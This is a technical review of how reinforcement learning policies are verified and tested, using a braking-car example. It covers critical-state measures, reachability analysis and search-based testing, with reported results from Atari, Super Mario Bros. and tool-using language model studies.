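# Verifying reinforcement learning policies by critical-state search and reachability analysis

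## Policies, properties and three kinds of state where behaviour changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward in future. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the state of the surroundings to an action. In most current work a neural network computes this rule, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a situation that did not arise in testing. Engineers nevertheless want to use such policies to control robots, vehicles and power systems, where one wrong action can do lasting damage. Verification is the attempt to establish, by something stronger than good test results, that a policy behaves as required.

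The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists its components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

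As an example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state is $(d, v)$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres and $v$ is the speed in metres per second. Every 0.1 s the policy either lets the car coast or brakes at 5 m/s². Coasting changes the state to $(d - 0.1v,\ v)$, and braking changes it to $(d - 0.1v + 0.025,\ v - 0.5)$ until the car stops. At 10 m/s the car covers 1 m between decisions and needs $10^2 / (2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop. The policy in this example coasts when $d \geq 12$ and brakes otherwise.

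The policy and environment form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next state and therefore the next action. Starting 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the car coasts until it is 11 m away, brakes for two seconds and stops 1 m short.

A property is a precise statement to be checked, such as "from every starting distance of 12 m or more at 10 m/s, the car never hits the obstacle", where stopping exactly at the obstacle counts as safe. Properties often use temporal logic operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a property might require that the car always avoids collisions and eventually reaches its destination.

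### Why a good average is not enough

Training raises the expected return $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This is an average over chance events and the starting states the designers sampled, so a high value does not show that a property holds from every starting state. Suppose a successful run scores 100 and a collision scores −100. A policy that collides once in a thousand runs averages 99.8. A cautious policy that never collides, but loses half a point per run by driving slowly, averages 99.5 and ranks lower.

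In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues show that policies can pass random testing on an easy task and still have unsafe inputs. They trained more than 250 policies to steer a particle to a target without hitting anything, and picked the best five. These reached the target in 91.3 to 97.3 per cent of runs, and none of them collided in 100 random trials. A formal check then found, for each of the five, inputs that would make it steer into a wall. In a separate measurement, the same five policies collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If those rates are per run, even the policy with the highest rate has a better than even chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

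More trials help, but the number needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. If a policy fails with probability $p$ per run, the chance that $N$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$, and pushing this below 5 per cent takes roughly $3/p$ runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall required over 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

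The choice of tests can also hide a failure completely. With the braking threshold lowered from 12 m to 10.5 m, a car that starts at 20 m coasts to 10 m, brakes, and stops just in time. A car that starts at 20.7 m is still above the threshold at 10.7 m, so it coasts once more, starts braking at 9.7 m and hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s. Half of all starting distances beyond 10.5 m lead to a collision. A tester who always started the car at a whole number of metres would miss all of these collisions.

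### One decision or a whole run

Some properties concern a single decision, such as that the policy never chooses a given action in a given region of states. An engineer can check such a property without modelling the environment. They write a condition $P$ on the network's input and a condition $Q$ that describes the unwanted output, then check whether any input $x$ satisfies both $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$, where $N$ is the network. Any such input is a counterexample, and the property holds if there are none.

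Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used checks of this kind to choose among 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. Each policy was a neural network that took seven laser distance readings plus the direction and distance of the target, and chose to go forward, turn left or turn right. All 780 had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of training runs, so their scores gave no basis for choosing between them. One property, "the robot does not collide at the next step", meant that the policy must not go forward when there was an obstacle ahead and a free side to turn to.

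They also looked for robots that alternate forever between turning left and right. Each turn is harmless on its own, so the check can find this failure only by linking several decisions, with the input of each depending on the output of the one before.

A claim about a whole run therefore has to include the environment. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, a 2020 paper, gives the standard form. Write $\mathrm{reach}_i(\pi, S_0)$ for the states that policy $\pi$ can bring about in $i$ steps from the starting states $S_0$, under worst-case behaviour of the environment, and $S_U$ for the unsafe states. The policy is safe if

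$$\Big(\bigcup_i \mathrm{reach}_i(\pi, S_0)\Big) \cap S_U = \varnothing .$$

When randomness makes it impossible to guarantee that a policy never reaches an unsafe state, a property can instead bound the probability of reaching one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps to stay below a chosen threshold from every starting state.

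Neither sort of claim implies the other. The policy with the 10.5 m threshold satisfies "never coast below 10 m" and still crashes from half its starting distances. Conversely, if the 12 m policy had a defect that made it coast when its speed was exactly 10 m/s and its distance was between 10 and 11 m, a single-decision check would flag the defect. But no run that starts at 10 m/s from 12 m or more would be affected, because the car would already have begun to slow down before it got that close. The unsafe inputs that Corsi and colleagues found need the same caution, because the check covered the whole input domain, including any inputs that no run would reach.

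The best-known example of this gap comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its early prototype used 45 small neural networks to compress a large table of turn commands. Engineers had computed the table by dynamic programming on an MDP, so the networks are policies as defined here, though they were not produced by reinforcement learning. Most research on these networks dealt with single decisions, such as whether they command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows commands instantly and an intruder that only flies straight. Even under these assumptions, they found near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute of computing. In one, the aircraft was already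 moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back towards that path.

Random simulation rarely finds unsafe runs in the same system. Bak and Tran counted an average of 17.07 per batch of 1.5 million encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when the vertical gap was still closing.

### Sound, complete, and merely searching

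A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite answer. Neither is enough alone, since a program that always replies "unknown" is sound and one that answers at random is complete. Methods that are both sound and complete exist for single decisions, but the problem is NP-complete for common kinds of network, and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with network size. Many practical tools are sound but not complete, so they leave some questions unanswered.

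The proof applies only to the model, which assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s². On a wet road the car might brake at only 4 m/s², and would then need 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. The policy that starts braking when the obstacle is less than 12 m away would hit it every time, even though the proof would still be correct for 5 m/s².

Falsification searches for one run that violates the property. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) contrast it with verification, which has to cover every run from every initial state. A falsifier can stop at the first failure, needs fewer assumptions about the system, and can handle larger systems, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the property holds. Ordinary testing is a form of falsification, however many runs it includes.

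### Critical states, the decision boundary and the safety frontier

Both proof and search require choosing which states to examine. Three kinds of state are candidates, and they are easy to confuse, partly because they lie close together in many systems. For the car at 10 m/s with the 12 m threshold, they are clearly separate.

The decision boundary is the set of states at which the policy switches from one action to another, here 12 m. It depends only on the policy, and crossing it does not necessarily matter. For example, if the policy fails to brake at 11.9 m, the car is at 10.9 m at the next decision. It then brakes and still stops 0.9 m short.

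A critical state is one in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. For the braking car, these states lie between 10 and 11 m. At 10.5 m, braking stops the car half a metre short, but one more step of coasting takes it to 9.5 m, where braking can no longer stop it in time. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives a motorway example. Whether a self-driving car speeds up or slows down a little matters very much when the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, but hardly at all when no other vehicle is nearby.

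The safety frontier separates the states from which the policy satisfies the property from those from which it does not. Here it lies at 10 m. The car crashes from states just inside 10 m even though the policy chooses the right action. These states are not critical if all that matters is whether the car collides, because both actions lead to a collision.

Changing the threshold shows what each notion depends on. All rows are for 10 m/s, and the critical states are identified assuming the best possible decisions afterwards.

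| Decision boundary | Critical states | Starting distances that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 to 11 m | below 10 m |
| 12 m | 10 to 11 m | below 10 m |
| 10.5 m | 10 to 11 m | below 10 m, then 10.5 to 11 m, 11.5 to 12 m, and so on |
| 9 m | 10 to 11 m | all |

The critical states do not change with the policy, because they follow from the car's brakes and the interval between decisions. The frontier also depends on the policy. At a threshold of 10.5 m it breaks up into stripes, and at 9 m it has no safe side. Both also depend on speed. At 5 m/s the car needs 2.5 m to stop and covers 0.5 m per decision, so the critical states lie between 2.5 and 3 m. At 11 m/s it needs 12.1 m to stop, so a policy that waits until 12 m always brakes too late.

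Which states are critical depends on what is assumed about later decisions. If the policy with the 10.5 m threshold makes all the later decisions, 11.7 m becomes critical too, because a car that coasts there will coast again at 10.7 m and crash. A policy's own estimate of what is critical can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy treats slowing down as critical when there is still plenty of room ahead.

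Usage varies between authors. *SafeAdapt* (2026) calls a state safety-critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. If an action counts as unsafe whenever a crash must follow, this definition includes every state below 10 m, where the choice of action no longer matters. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines boundary states as those with at least one successor from which failure is unavoidable. For the car, these are the critical states, and they are unrelated to the decision boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws its boundary around dead ends, which are states from which no policy can avoid failure. That boundary stays at 10 m in every row of the table, wherever the frontier lies.

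The frontier is also more useful than a plain verdict of safe or unsafe. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) separates two problems: whether a policy is safe from all of a given set of starting states and, if it is not, from which of them it is safe. An operator who knows which starting states are safe can still use a flawed policy from those states.

One of two strategies for checking a policy is to concentrate testing, proof and explanation on selected states, those where a decision matters most or where behaviour changes. Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall by the humanoid when they chose starting postures that a learned predictor rated as risky. This strategy can miss failures in the states that the selection leaves out.

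The other strategy is reachability analysis, which encloses every state that the closed loop can enter. Suppose the car uses the 12 m threshold and starts at 10 m/s, anywhere from 20 m up to, but not including, 21 m from the obstacle. After nine decisions it is between 11 and 12 m away, so it brakes and stops between 1 and 2 m short. This short calculation covers infinitely many runs, one for each starting distance in the interval. With a neural network in the loop, the exact set can rarely be computed, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all the reachable states and possibly others. If that larger set avoids the obstacle, the car must avoid it too.

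## Measuring how much a decision matters in a state

To find critical states in a system larger than the braking example, an engineer needs a score for each state that is high where the choice of action matters and low elsewhere. Most such scores are computed from the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Suppose the car with the 12 m threshold receives a reward of 1 for stopping in time and 0 for a collision, with no discounting. At 10 m/s and 10.5 m from the obstacle, braking has a value of 1 and coasting has a value of 0. At the same speed, both actions have a value of 1 at 15 m and 0 at 9 m.

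In a realistic task, nobody knows these values exactly. Many training algorithms learn to estimate them, and the measures that take the least computation use those estimates. Others use only the policy's action probabilities, and those that take the most computation rerun the system with some actions changed. None of these measures provides a proof, unlike the rankings that a model checker can compute from a finite model of the environment.

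### Three summaries of the action values

The simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses this gap for policies that play Atari video games. The gap is adapted from a measure that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 for choosing the best moments to attack a policy. It can be computed from the learned values for the current state alone, but it leaves out all values between the highest and lowest. Values of 1.0, 0.99 and 0 therefore give the same gap as values of 1.0, 0 and 0, even though taking the second action instead of the first loses only 0.01 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

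Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one, and call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the expected cost of acting at random once instead of choosing the best action. Its weakness is dilution: if one action out of 200 causes a crash and the rest are harmless, the crash hardly moves the average.

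Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the spread of possible returns in a state and calculate how much of that spread disappears, on average, once the action is fixed. The answer is the variance of the action values,

$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a}\,[Q(s,a)],$$

with every action weighted equally. They tried it on an 11-by-11 maze whose middle column is all cliff except for one cell, and the variance was highest at that cell. In the game Breakout it was high while the paddle still had to reach the ball, and low once the paddle was certain to hit it.

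Using the scores to guide exploration also sped up learning. In critical states the agent took the best action it knew 95 per cent of the time, and it explored more freely elsewhere. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path through the maze fell from 22,815 to 6,450, which is some evidence that the scores reflect a real property of the task.

The three summaries can disagree. Grushin and colleagues give an example with 21 actions, in which the policy's choice earns 100 and each of the other 20 earns −100. In a second case, the rewards are spread evenly from −100 to 100. The gap is 200 in both. A random action earns on average about 190 less than the policy's choice in the first case and 100 less in the second, but the variance is about 1,814 in the first and 3,667 in the second. Variance is therefore lower for a state with one safe action and many disastrous ones than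 for a state with evenly spread outcomes.

### Confidence and consequence

When no learned values are available, Huang and colleagues fall back on the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. They call a state critical if the entropy of those probabilities,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

is below a threshold. Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action, and with two actions it reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when both are equally likely. The test needs nothing but the policy's output. It assumes that a policy with a strong preference has a good reason for it.

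A small example shows how that assumption can fail. In state 1, two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.98, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. In state 2, the values are 1.0 and 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

| Measure | State 1 | State 2 | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (low means critical) | 0.06 | 0.69 | State 1 |
| Difference in log probability | 4.60 | 0.20 | State 1 |
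| Best value minus worst | 0.02 | 0.80 | State 2 |
| Best value minus average | 0.01 | 0.40 | State 2 |
| Variance of values | 0.0001 | 0.16 | State 2 |

The measures based on probabilities pick state 1, where the choice hardly matters. A policy's confidence is separate from the consequence of its choice, and the dangerous states are those like state 2, where the consequence is high and the margin between the actions is small. If the policy draws its actions at random from these probabilities, it loses an average of 0.36 per visit to state 2 and 0.0002 per visit to state 1. If it always takes the more probable action, it loses nothing in either state, but a slight sensor error in state 2 may reverse the choice.

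A policy can also be confident and wrong. If it chose the bad action in state 2 with probability 0.99, the entropy would be 0.06 and the gap 0.8, the same as if it chose the good action with that probability. The expected shortfall, $\max_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)Q(s,a)$, separates these cases by combining the policy's probabilities with the action values. It is 0.79 for the confidently wrong policy and 0.008 for the confidently right one. The shortfall is only reliable if the values are right, and a policy trained on wrong values will usually have the same errors.

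Entropy is more informative if training encourages the policy to act randomly where the choice is unimportant. Ordinary training does not, and it can produce a policy that is almost deterministic everywhere, so that every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus $\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$ to the reward at each step. A policy trained perfectly in this way chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,a)$ includes later bonuses.

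With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the values in the example, the probabilities would be about 0.55 and 0.45 in state 1 and 0.9997 and 0.0003 in state 2, so the entropy test would correctly pick state 2. But the result depends on $\alpha$. At 0.001 the policy would be nearly deterministic in both states, and at 10 it would be nearly indifferent in both. Real training also falls short of this ideal. Huang and colleagues found the value-based test more reliable in practice, because a policy may learn to gain entropy through quirks of the environment. For instance, if the environment clips extreme actions to a limit, the policy can vary its output beyond that limit without changing what the agent does.

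### Learned masks and changed runs

Some methods train a second network to find the important steps. In StateMask, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), this network selects steps at which the agent's action is replaced with a random one. It is trained to select as many steps as it can without lowering the agent's performance, so the remaining steps are the critical ones. *RICE* (2024) reports explanations of similar fidelity with much more efficient training, and uses them to improve policies whose training has stalled.

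A mask evaluates decisions jointly, which can make the result arbitrary. Suppose the car is 11.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, which leaves it 1.5 m to spare. Coasting by mistake at either of the first two decisions uses up at most 1 m, but coasting at both uses up 2 m and causes a crash. A mask can therefore randomise either decision but not both, and nothing in the task determines which one it marks as critical.

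A ranking of decisions is also possible from the results of whole runs, with no second network. In each run, a tester changes the action in a random selection of states and records whether the run fails. The score of a state $s$ is then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{action in } s \text{ changed}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{action in } s \text{ unchanged}).$$

This requires a simulator and a test for failure, but no action values. States that few runs visit get unreliable scores, and the scores depend on how many other actions the tester changes. In the braking example, if the tester changes each of the first two decisions with probability $r$ and leaves the rest unchanged, both decisions get a score of $r$. If the tester changed only one decision per run, both would get a score of zero.

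Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, need only recorded states and the return of each run. Their Deep State Identifier has a predictor $G$, which estimates the return $y$ from a sequence of video frames $\mathbf{s}$, and a detector $D$, which gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. They train the detector to minimise

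$$\lambda_s L\big(G(\mathbf{s} \circ D(\mathbf{s})), y\big) + \lambda_r \lVert D(\mathbf{s}) \rVert_1 - \lambda_v L\big(G(\mathbf{s} \circ (1 - D(\mathbf{s}))), y\big),$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $\circ$ multiplies each frame by its weight, and the $\lambda$ factors set the balance between the terms. The first term keeps enough frames to predict the return, the second keeps their number small, and the third makes the discarded frames useless for prediction. On a task with a locked door and a key, the detector matched hand-labelled critical states with an F1 score (which combines missed states and false alarms) of 80 per cent. With the first term alone, the score was 69 per cent.

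In the game Pong, disturbing the policy's actions in the 30 frames that the detector weighted highest, out of about 200, lowered the win rate by 78 points, compared with 65 for the best earlier method. When a detector trained on one policy was applied to policies it had not seen, the win rate fell by only 31 to 40 points, whereas disturbing 30 random frames lowered it by 50 to 63. Training the detector on several policies increased the drop to between 77 and 85 points.

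A deeper problem with using such a detector to look for critical states is that it finds frames that predict the return, even when the agent can no longer change it. A picture of the car 9 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s predicts a crash perfectly, but by then neither action can prevent it.

### True criticality and safety margins

Grushin and colleagues object that most of these measures cannot be checked against ground truth. The usual test disturbs the policy in the states with the highest scores and records how much its performance drops. This test exposes false alarms but misses critical states with low scores, because it does not disturb the policy there.

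Their remedy is to define the quantity that a measure ought to predict. Let $\pi'(t,n)$ be a policy that acts like $\pi$ except at the $n$ steps beginning at time $t$, when it picks every action uniformly at random. The true criticality is the expected loss of discounted reward:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma], \qquad R_\gamma = \sum_{k \geq t}\gamma^{k-t} r_k .$$

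The result is in the same units as the reward. The safety margin is the largest $n$ for which taking any number of random actions up to $n$ reduces the reward by at most a user-chosen tolerance $\zeta$.

When the car with the 12 m threshold is at 12.5 m and moving at 10 m/s, one or two random actions don't cause a crash. Even if both are coasting, the policy takes over at 10.5 m and stops the car in time. Three random actions cause a crash only if all three are coasting, so the true criticality is 1/8. With four random actions, any three coasting steps cause a crash, and the true criticality rises to 5/16. At a tolerance of 0.2, the safety margin is therefore three actions. At 10.5 m, a single random action causes a crash half the time, so the margin is zero.

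Estimating true criticality takes repeated simulation. Grushin and colleagues save the state of the game, play on with the policy, then return to the saved state and replay from it at least ten times with random actions. They stop each replay after 459 steps because, at a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards count for less than 1 per cent of their original value. If the simulator cannot save states, replaying the same actions from the start can recreate the state, but only in a deterministic environment.

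True criticality is too slow to measure while a system is running, so it is paired with a proxy criticality, a quick measure that tends to rise and fall with it. For policies trained with APE-X, which learns action values, the proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest action values. For policies trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it is the gap between the largest and smallest log probabilities.

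They calibrated both proxies on Pong and on Beamrider, a shooting game, using one moment from each of 1,000 episodes per policy. They picked half of these moments at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy values, since high values are rare in normal play. At each moment they estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. For each proxy value, they found the 95th percentile of true criticality and derived a safety margin from it. Collecting the data for both games and both algorithms took about a week on one computer, but looking up a margin afterwards is almost instant.

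The match between the proxy and true criticality was noisy. For the A3C policy on Pong, some states with mid-range proxy values seemed to matter more than the proxy indicated. The margins depend on the 95 per cent level rather than the average, so they become more conservative to account for this. On 200 moments held back for testing, true criticality stayed within the predicted level in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. The guarantee is loose with so few samples, and by the paper's rough calculation, true coverage could fall 8 to 10 percentage points short of 95 per cent.

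On Beamrider, margins shrank as the agent approached destruction. At a tolerance of 0.5, the A3C policy's margin averaged 3.09 random actions over whole episodes, but 0.53 at one step before destruction. In 47 per cent of its losses, the last proxy value before destruction was among the highest 5 per cent of all values, which correspond to the smallest margins. If the proxy were unrelated to losses, the figure would be about 5 per cent.

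Grushin and colleagues conclude that a human who supervised 5 per cent of decisions might prevent nearly half of the losses. This is optimistic because the figure for the APE-X policy was 22 per cent, nobody intervened in the experiment, and a warning one step before destruction may come too late to help.

The confidence-based proxy gave the better result, which does not contradict the two-state example. Because the two policies learned by different algorithms, the comparison cannot show which proxy is better, but it does show that confidence can be a useful signal when training has linked a policy's confidence to the consequences of its decisions.

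Grushin and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the definition. It measures the harm from departing from the policy, so it is low when the policy itself is making the mistake. For example, the car with the 10.5 m threshold coasts at 10.7 m and crashes. One random action in that state would have a one-half chance of being braking, which would save the car, so the true criticality is −1/2. The safety margin is unlimited in this state, and also at 9 m, where the car crashes whatever it does.

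In practice the proxy often stays high in such states, because the network has learned from similar situations in which the right action mattered. The Beamrider figures fit that explanation. Learning from similar situations offers little protection, however, against a policy that makes the same mistake in all of them.

### Thresholds and errors in learned values

Most of the measures need a cut-off above which a state counts as critical, and there is no principled way to choose one. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the value gap by 10 and the variance by 100 without changing the task. Karino and colleagues avoid this dependence on reward scale by counting the top 10 per cent of states as critical. But that rule labels states as critical even in a task that has no critical states, and it misses most of them in a task where a third of the states are critical.

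Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, call the threshold arbitrary and don't use one. Their agents choose economic and energy policies in a simplified model of the world's climate. They subtract the average of the policy network's raw output scores from the largest score, and plot the difference along 1,000 runs. When two agents were trained together with the same reward, the difference was large for both at the start, but stayed large towards the end for only one of them. So even without a threshold, this measure can vary from one trained policy to another. The tolerance $\zeta$ of Grushin and colleagues is also the user's choice, but unlike the threshold, it has a meaning: the amount of reward the user is prepared to lose.

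Errors in the learned values make the measured gap unreliable, whatever the cut-off. If each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured gap will average 0.11 for two equally good actions and 0.36 for 18. Errors of this size would hide the true gap of 0.02 in state 1. They are likely to be larger in states rarely visited in training, which may include the ones just before an accident.

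The most troublesome error occurs at the decision boundary. A policy that picks the one of two actions with the higher learned value switches where the learned values are equal, so the learned gap there is zero. If the car's threshold came from learned values and lay at 10.5 m, the learned gap would be zero in the middle of the region where the choice matters most. A search for large learned gaps would then miss the states where the policy is about to choose wrongly.

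That is a reason to examine the decision boundary as well, and mapping it can take much less work than mapping the whole state space. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies how hard it is to reconstruct an optimal policy by querying it as a black box. Under certain regularity conditions, the difficulty depends on the geometry of the boundary and not on the number of states. For example, if the car's policy has a single threshold somewhere between 0 and 100 m, repeated halving finds it to within a centimetre in 14 queries, whereas checking every centimetre takes 10,000.

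Pokou's theory concerns optimal policies with a regular structure, such as a threshold, but a trained network may not have such a structure. Halving would miss a narrow band of distances where a defective network coasts when it should brake.

### Critical states of language models that use tools

The same measurement problem arises when a language model works through a task over several turns by calling software tools. Here an action is a whole reply, and there is usually no learned table of values. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, try to identify which replies in a conversation are worth training. They score each reply with a local reward $z$. They call a type of situation critical if the reply affects the final result only through $z$, some reply scores better on average than a reference model does, and the average score varies between the replies the model actually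 gives.

Varying rewards alone are not enough. In one group of trial runs, the model gave the same kind of reply every time, a correct refusal to act without the tool it needed. The reward still jumped between 0 and 1 because of what happened later in the conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore split the variance in a situation $x$ into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid x,a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x,a)\big],$$

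and keep only the first, which comes from differences between replies. To estimate it, they generate several replies to the same conversation so far, then continue the conversation several times from each reply. This is the variance of Karino and colleagues with sampling in place of learned values.

They tested it with the language model Gemma 4 on tasks in which a necessary tool becomes available one turn late. The variance was 0.0267 for the reply after the tool arrived and 0.0103 for the reply before. Training the later reply raised accuracy from 14 to 28.3 per cent, while training the earlier one lowered it to 9.5 per cent. On tasks where the user supplies a necessary detail late, the variance was higher for the earlier reply, and training that reply raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the alternative. The evidence is limited to these two kinds of task,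 and each alternative was trained only once.

The weighting makes this measure less suitable for safety checks. Chen and colleagues weight each reply by how often the model gives it. This makes sense for training, because a model learns little from replies it almost never tries. With the values of state 2 and equal weights, the variance is 0.16. If the policy chose the good action 99 per cent of the time, the weighted variance would fall to 0.006, although the bad action would be just as harmful whenever the policy took it.

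## Searching for dangerous states by running the policy

A criticality score can rank only the states a tester has already collected, and ordinary runs of a well-trained policy contain few dangerous ones. Search-based testing looks for dangerous states by running the system many times, using earlier results to choose what to run next. It is a form of falsification, and it needs a simulator but no equations for the environment.

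### Backtracking to find boundary states

The method in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* begins without the policy under test. A depth-first search picks the actions itself and looks for one run that completes the task:

1. From the current state, take an action that the search has not yet tried there.
2. If the next state is unsafe, go back and try another action.
3. If no action is left to try, mark the state as explored and go back one state further.
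4. On reaching the goal, stop. The states still on the path form the reference run.

The boundary states are those on the reference run where the search first entered a branch that it had to abandon.

If the environment is random, the same action can lead to different states, so the search repeats each action. Seeing an outcome of probability $p$ with confidence $c$ takes $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ repetitions, which is 22 for a probability of 0.1 and a confidence of 90 per cent. That confidence applies to each outcome separately, so if 100 such outcomes occur at different points, the chance of seeing them all is about 0.003 per cent.

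Suppose the braking car starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the search always tries coasting first. The car hits the obstacle, and the search backtracks to 10 m from it, the last point where braking can still prevent a collision. From there the car must brake at every step, but the search still tries coasting first each time, so it records 20 boundary states, one for each speed from 10 down to 0.5 m/s. A search that tries braking first stops the car 10 m before the obstacle on the first attempt and records no boundary states.

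The list of boundary states therefore depends on the order of the actions, and it covers only one route through the task. It can also contain false alarms, because the search abandons branches that lead back to states it has already visited, even if they are harmless.

A test replays the recorded actions up to a chosen state and then lets the policy act for a fixed number of steps. The test fails if the policy reaches an unsafe state within those steps. The simple test suite uses the boundary states, and the interval suite adds neighbouring states on the reference run. The action-coverage suite goes back $k$ steps from each boundary state and tries every combination of $k$ actions before the policy takes over. Some of its tests are impossible to pass. For example, coasting from 10 m takes the car to 9 m, where every policy crashes.

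The faulty policy with the 10.5 m threshold passes the simple suite for the car because it brakes in all 20 boundary states. But it crashes from starts such as 20.7 m, which this search never visits.

### The Super Mario Bros. experiment

The method's first trial used agents that had learned to play the first level of Super Mario Bros. from screen images. The "2-moves" agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The "basic" agent could also run slowly in either direction, and the "right-complex" agent could not run left but could press up and down. Each agent trained for 80,000 episodes. The search used only the 2-moves agent's two moves and took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster. Each test ran ten times, with the agent in control for 40 steps.

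Every agent failed some tests in every suite. On the simple suite, the 2-moves agent failed about 10 per cent of the tests and the right-complex agent about 38 per cent. The right-complex agent could make both of the moves that the search had used to escape, so a lack of options does not explain the difference. Failures were rarest at the early boundary states, which the agents had met most often in training. The interval suite found failures near two boundary states where the simple suite had found none. On the game's second level, even the safest agent failed almost every time at several boundary states.

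These percentages are useful mainly for comparing the agents, since all three faced the same situations. They are not failure rates in ordinary play, because the tests put an agent in situations it might never enter on its own.

To judge performance as well as safety, a tester needs a standard of comparison, but nobody knows the best possible score. The method creates a standard by fuzzing, which means altering inputs at random. A genetic algorithm starts from the reference run, then repeatedly changes and recombines action sequences, favouring those that score well and visit new states. It ran for 50 generations of 50 sequences and kept the fittest of each generation.

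The tester plays the first 20 actions of a fuzzed run, lets the agent take over, and compares its total reward with that of the complete fuzzed run. In further tests, the agent takes over after 40 actions, 60 actions and so on. When the agents took over early, only the 2-moves agent trained for the full 80,000 episodes beat the fuzzed runs. Losing to a fuzzed run proves that a better run exists, but an agent that wins may still be far from optimal.

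Reward only partly predicted safety. Across agents, stages of training and test suites, the correlation between average reward and failure rate was −0.7, so agents with higher rewards tended to be safer. But among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest had the lowest reward.

### Breeding failures from the policy's own runs

Boundary states come from the task, whichever policy is under test. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for failing runs of one particular policy. Their tool, STARLA, applies a genetic algorithm to whole episodes and tries to minimise three quantities:

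- the total reward;
- the predicted probability that the episode contains no failure;
- the average gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the runner-up.

A small gap in the third quantity means that a slight change to the state could make the policy act differently.

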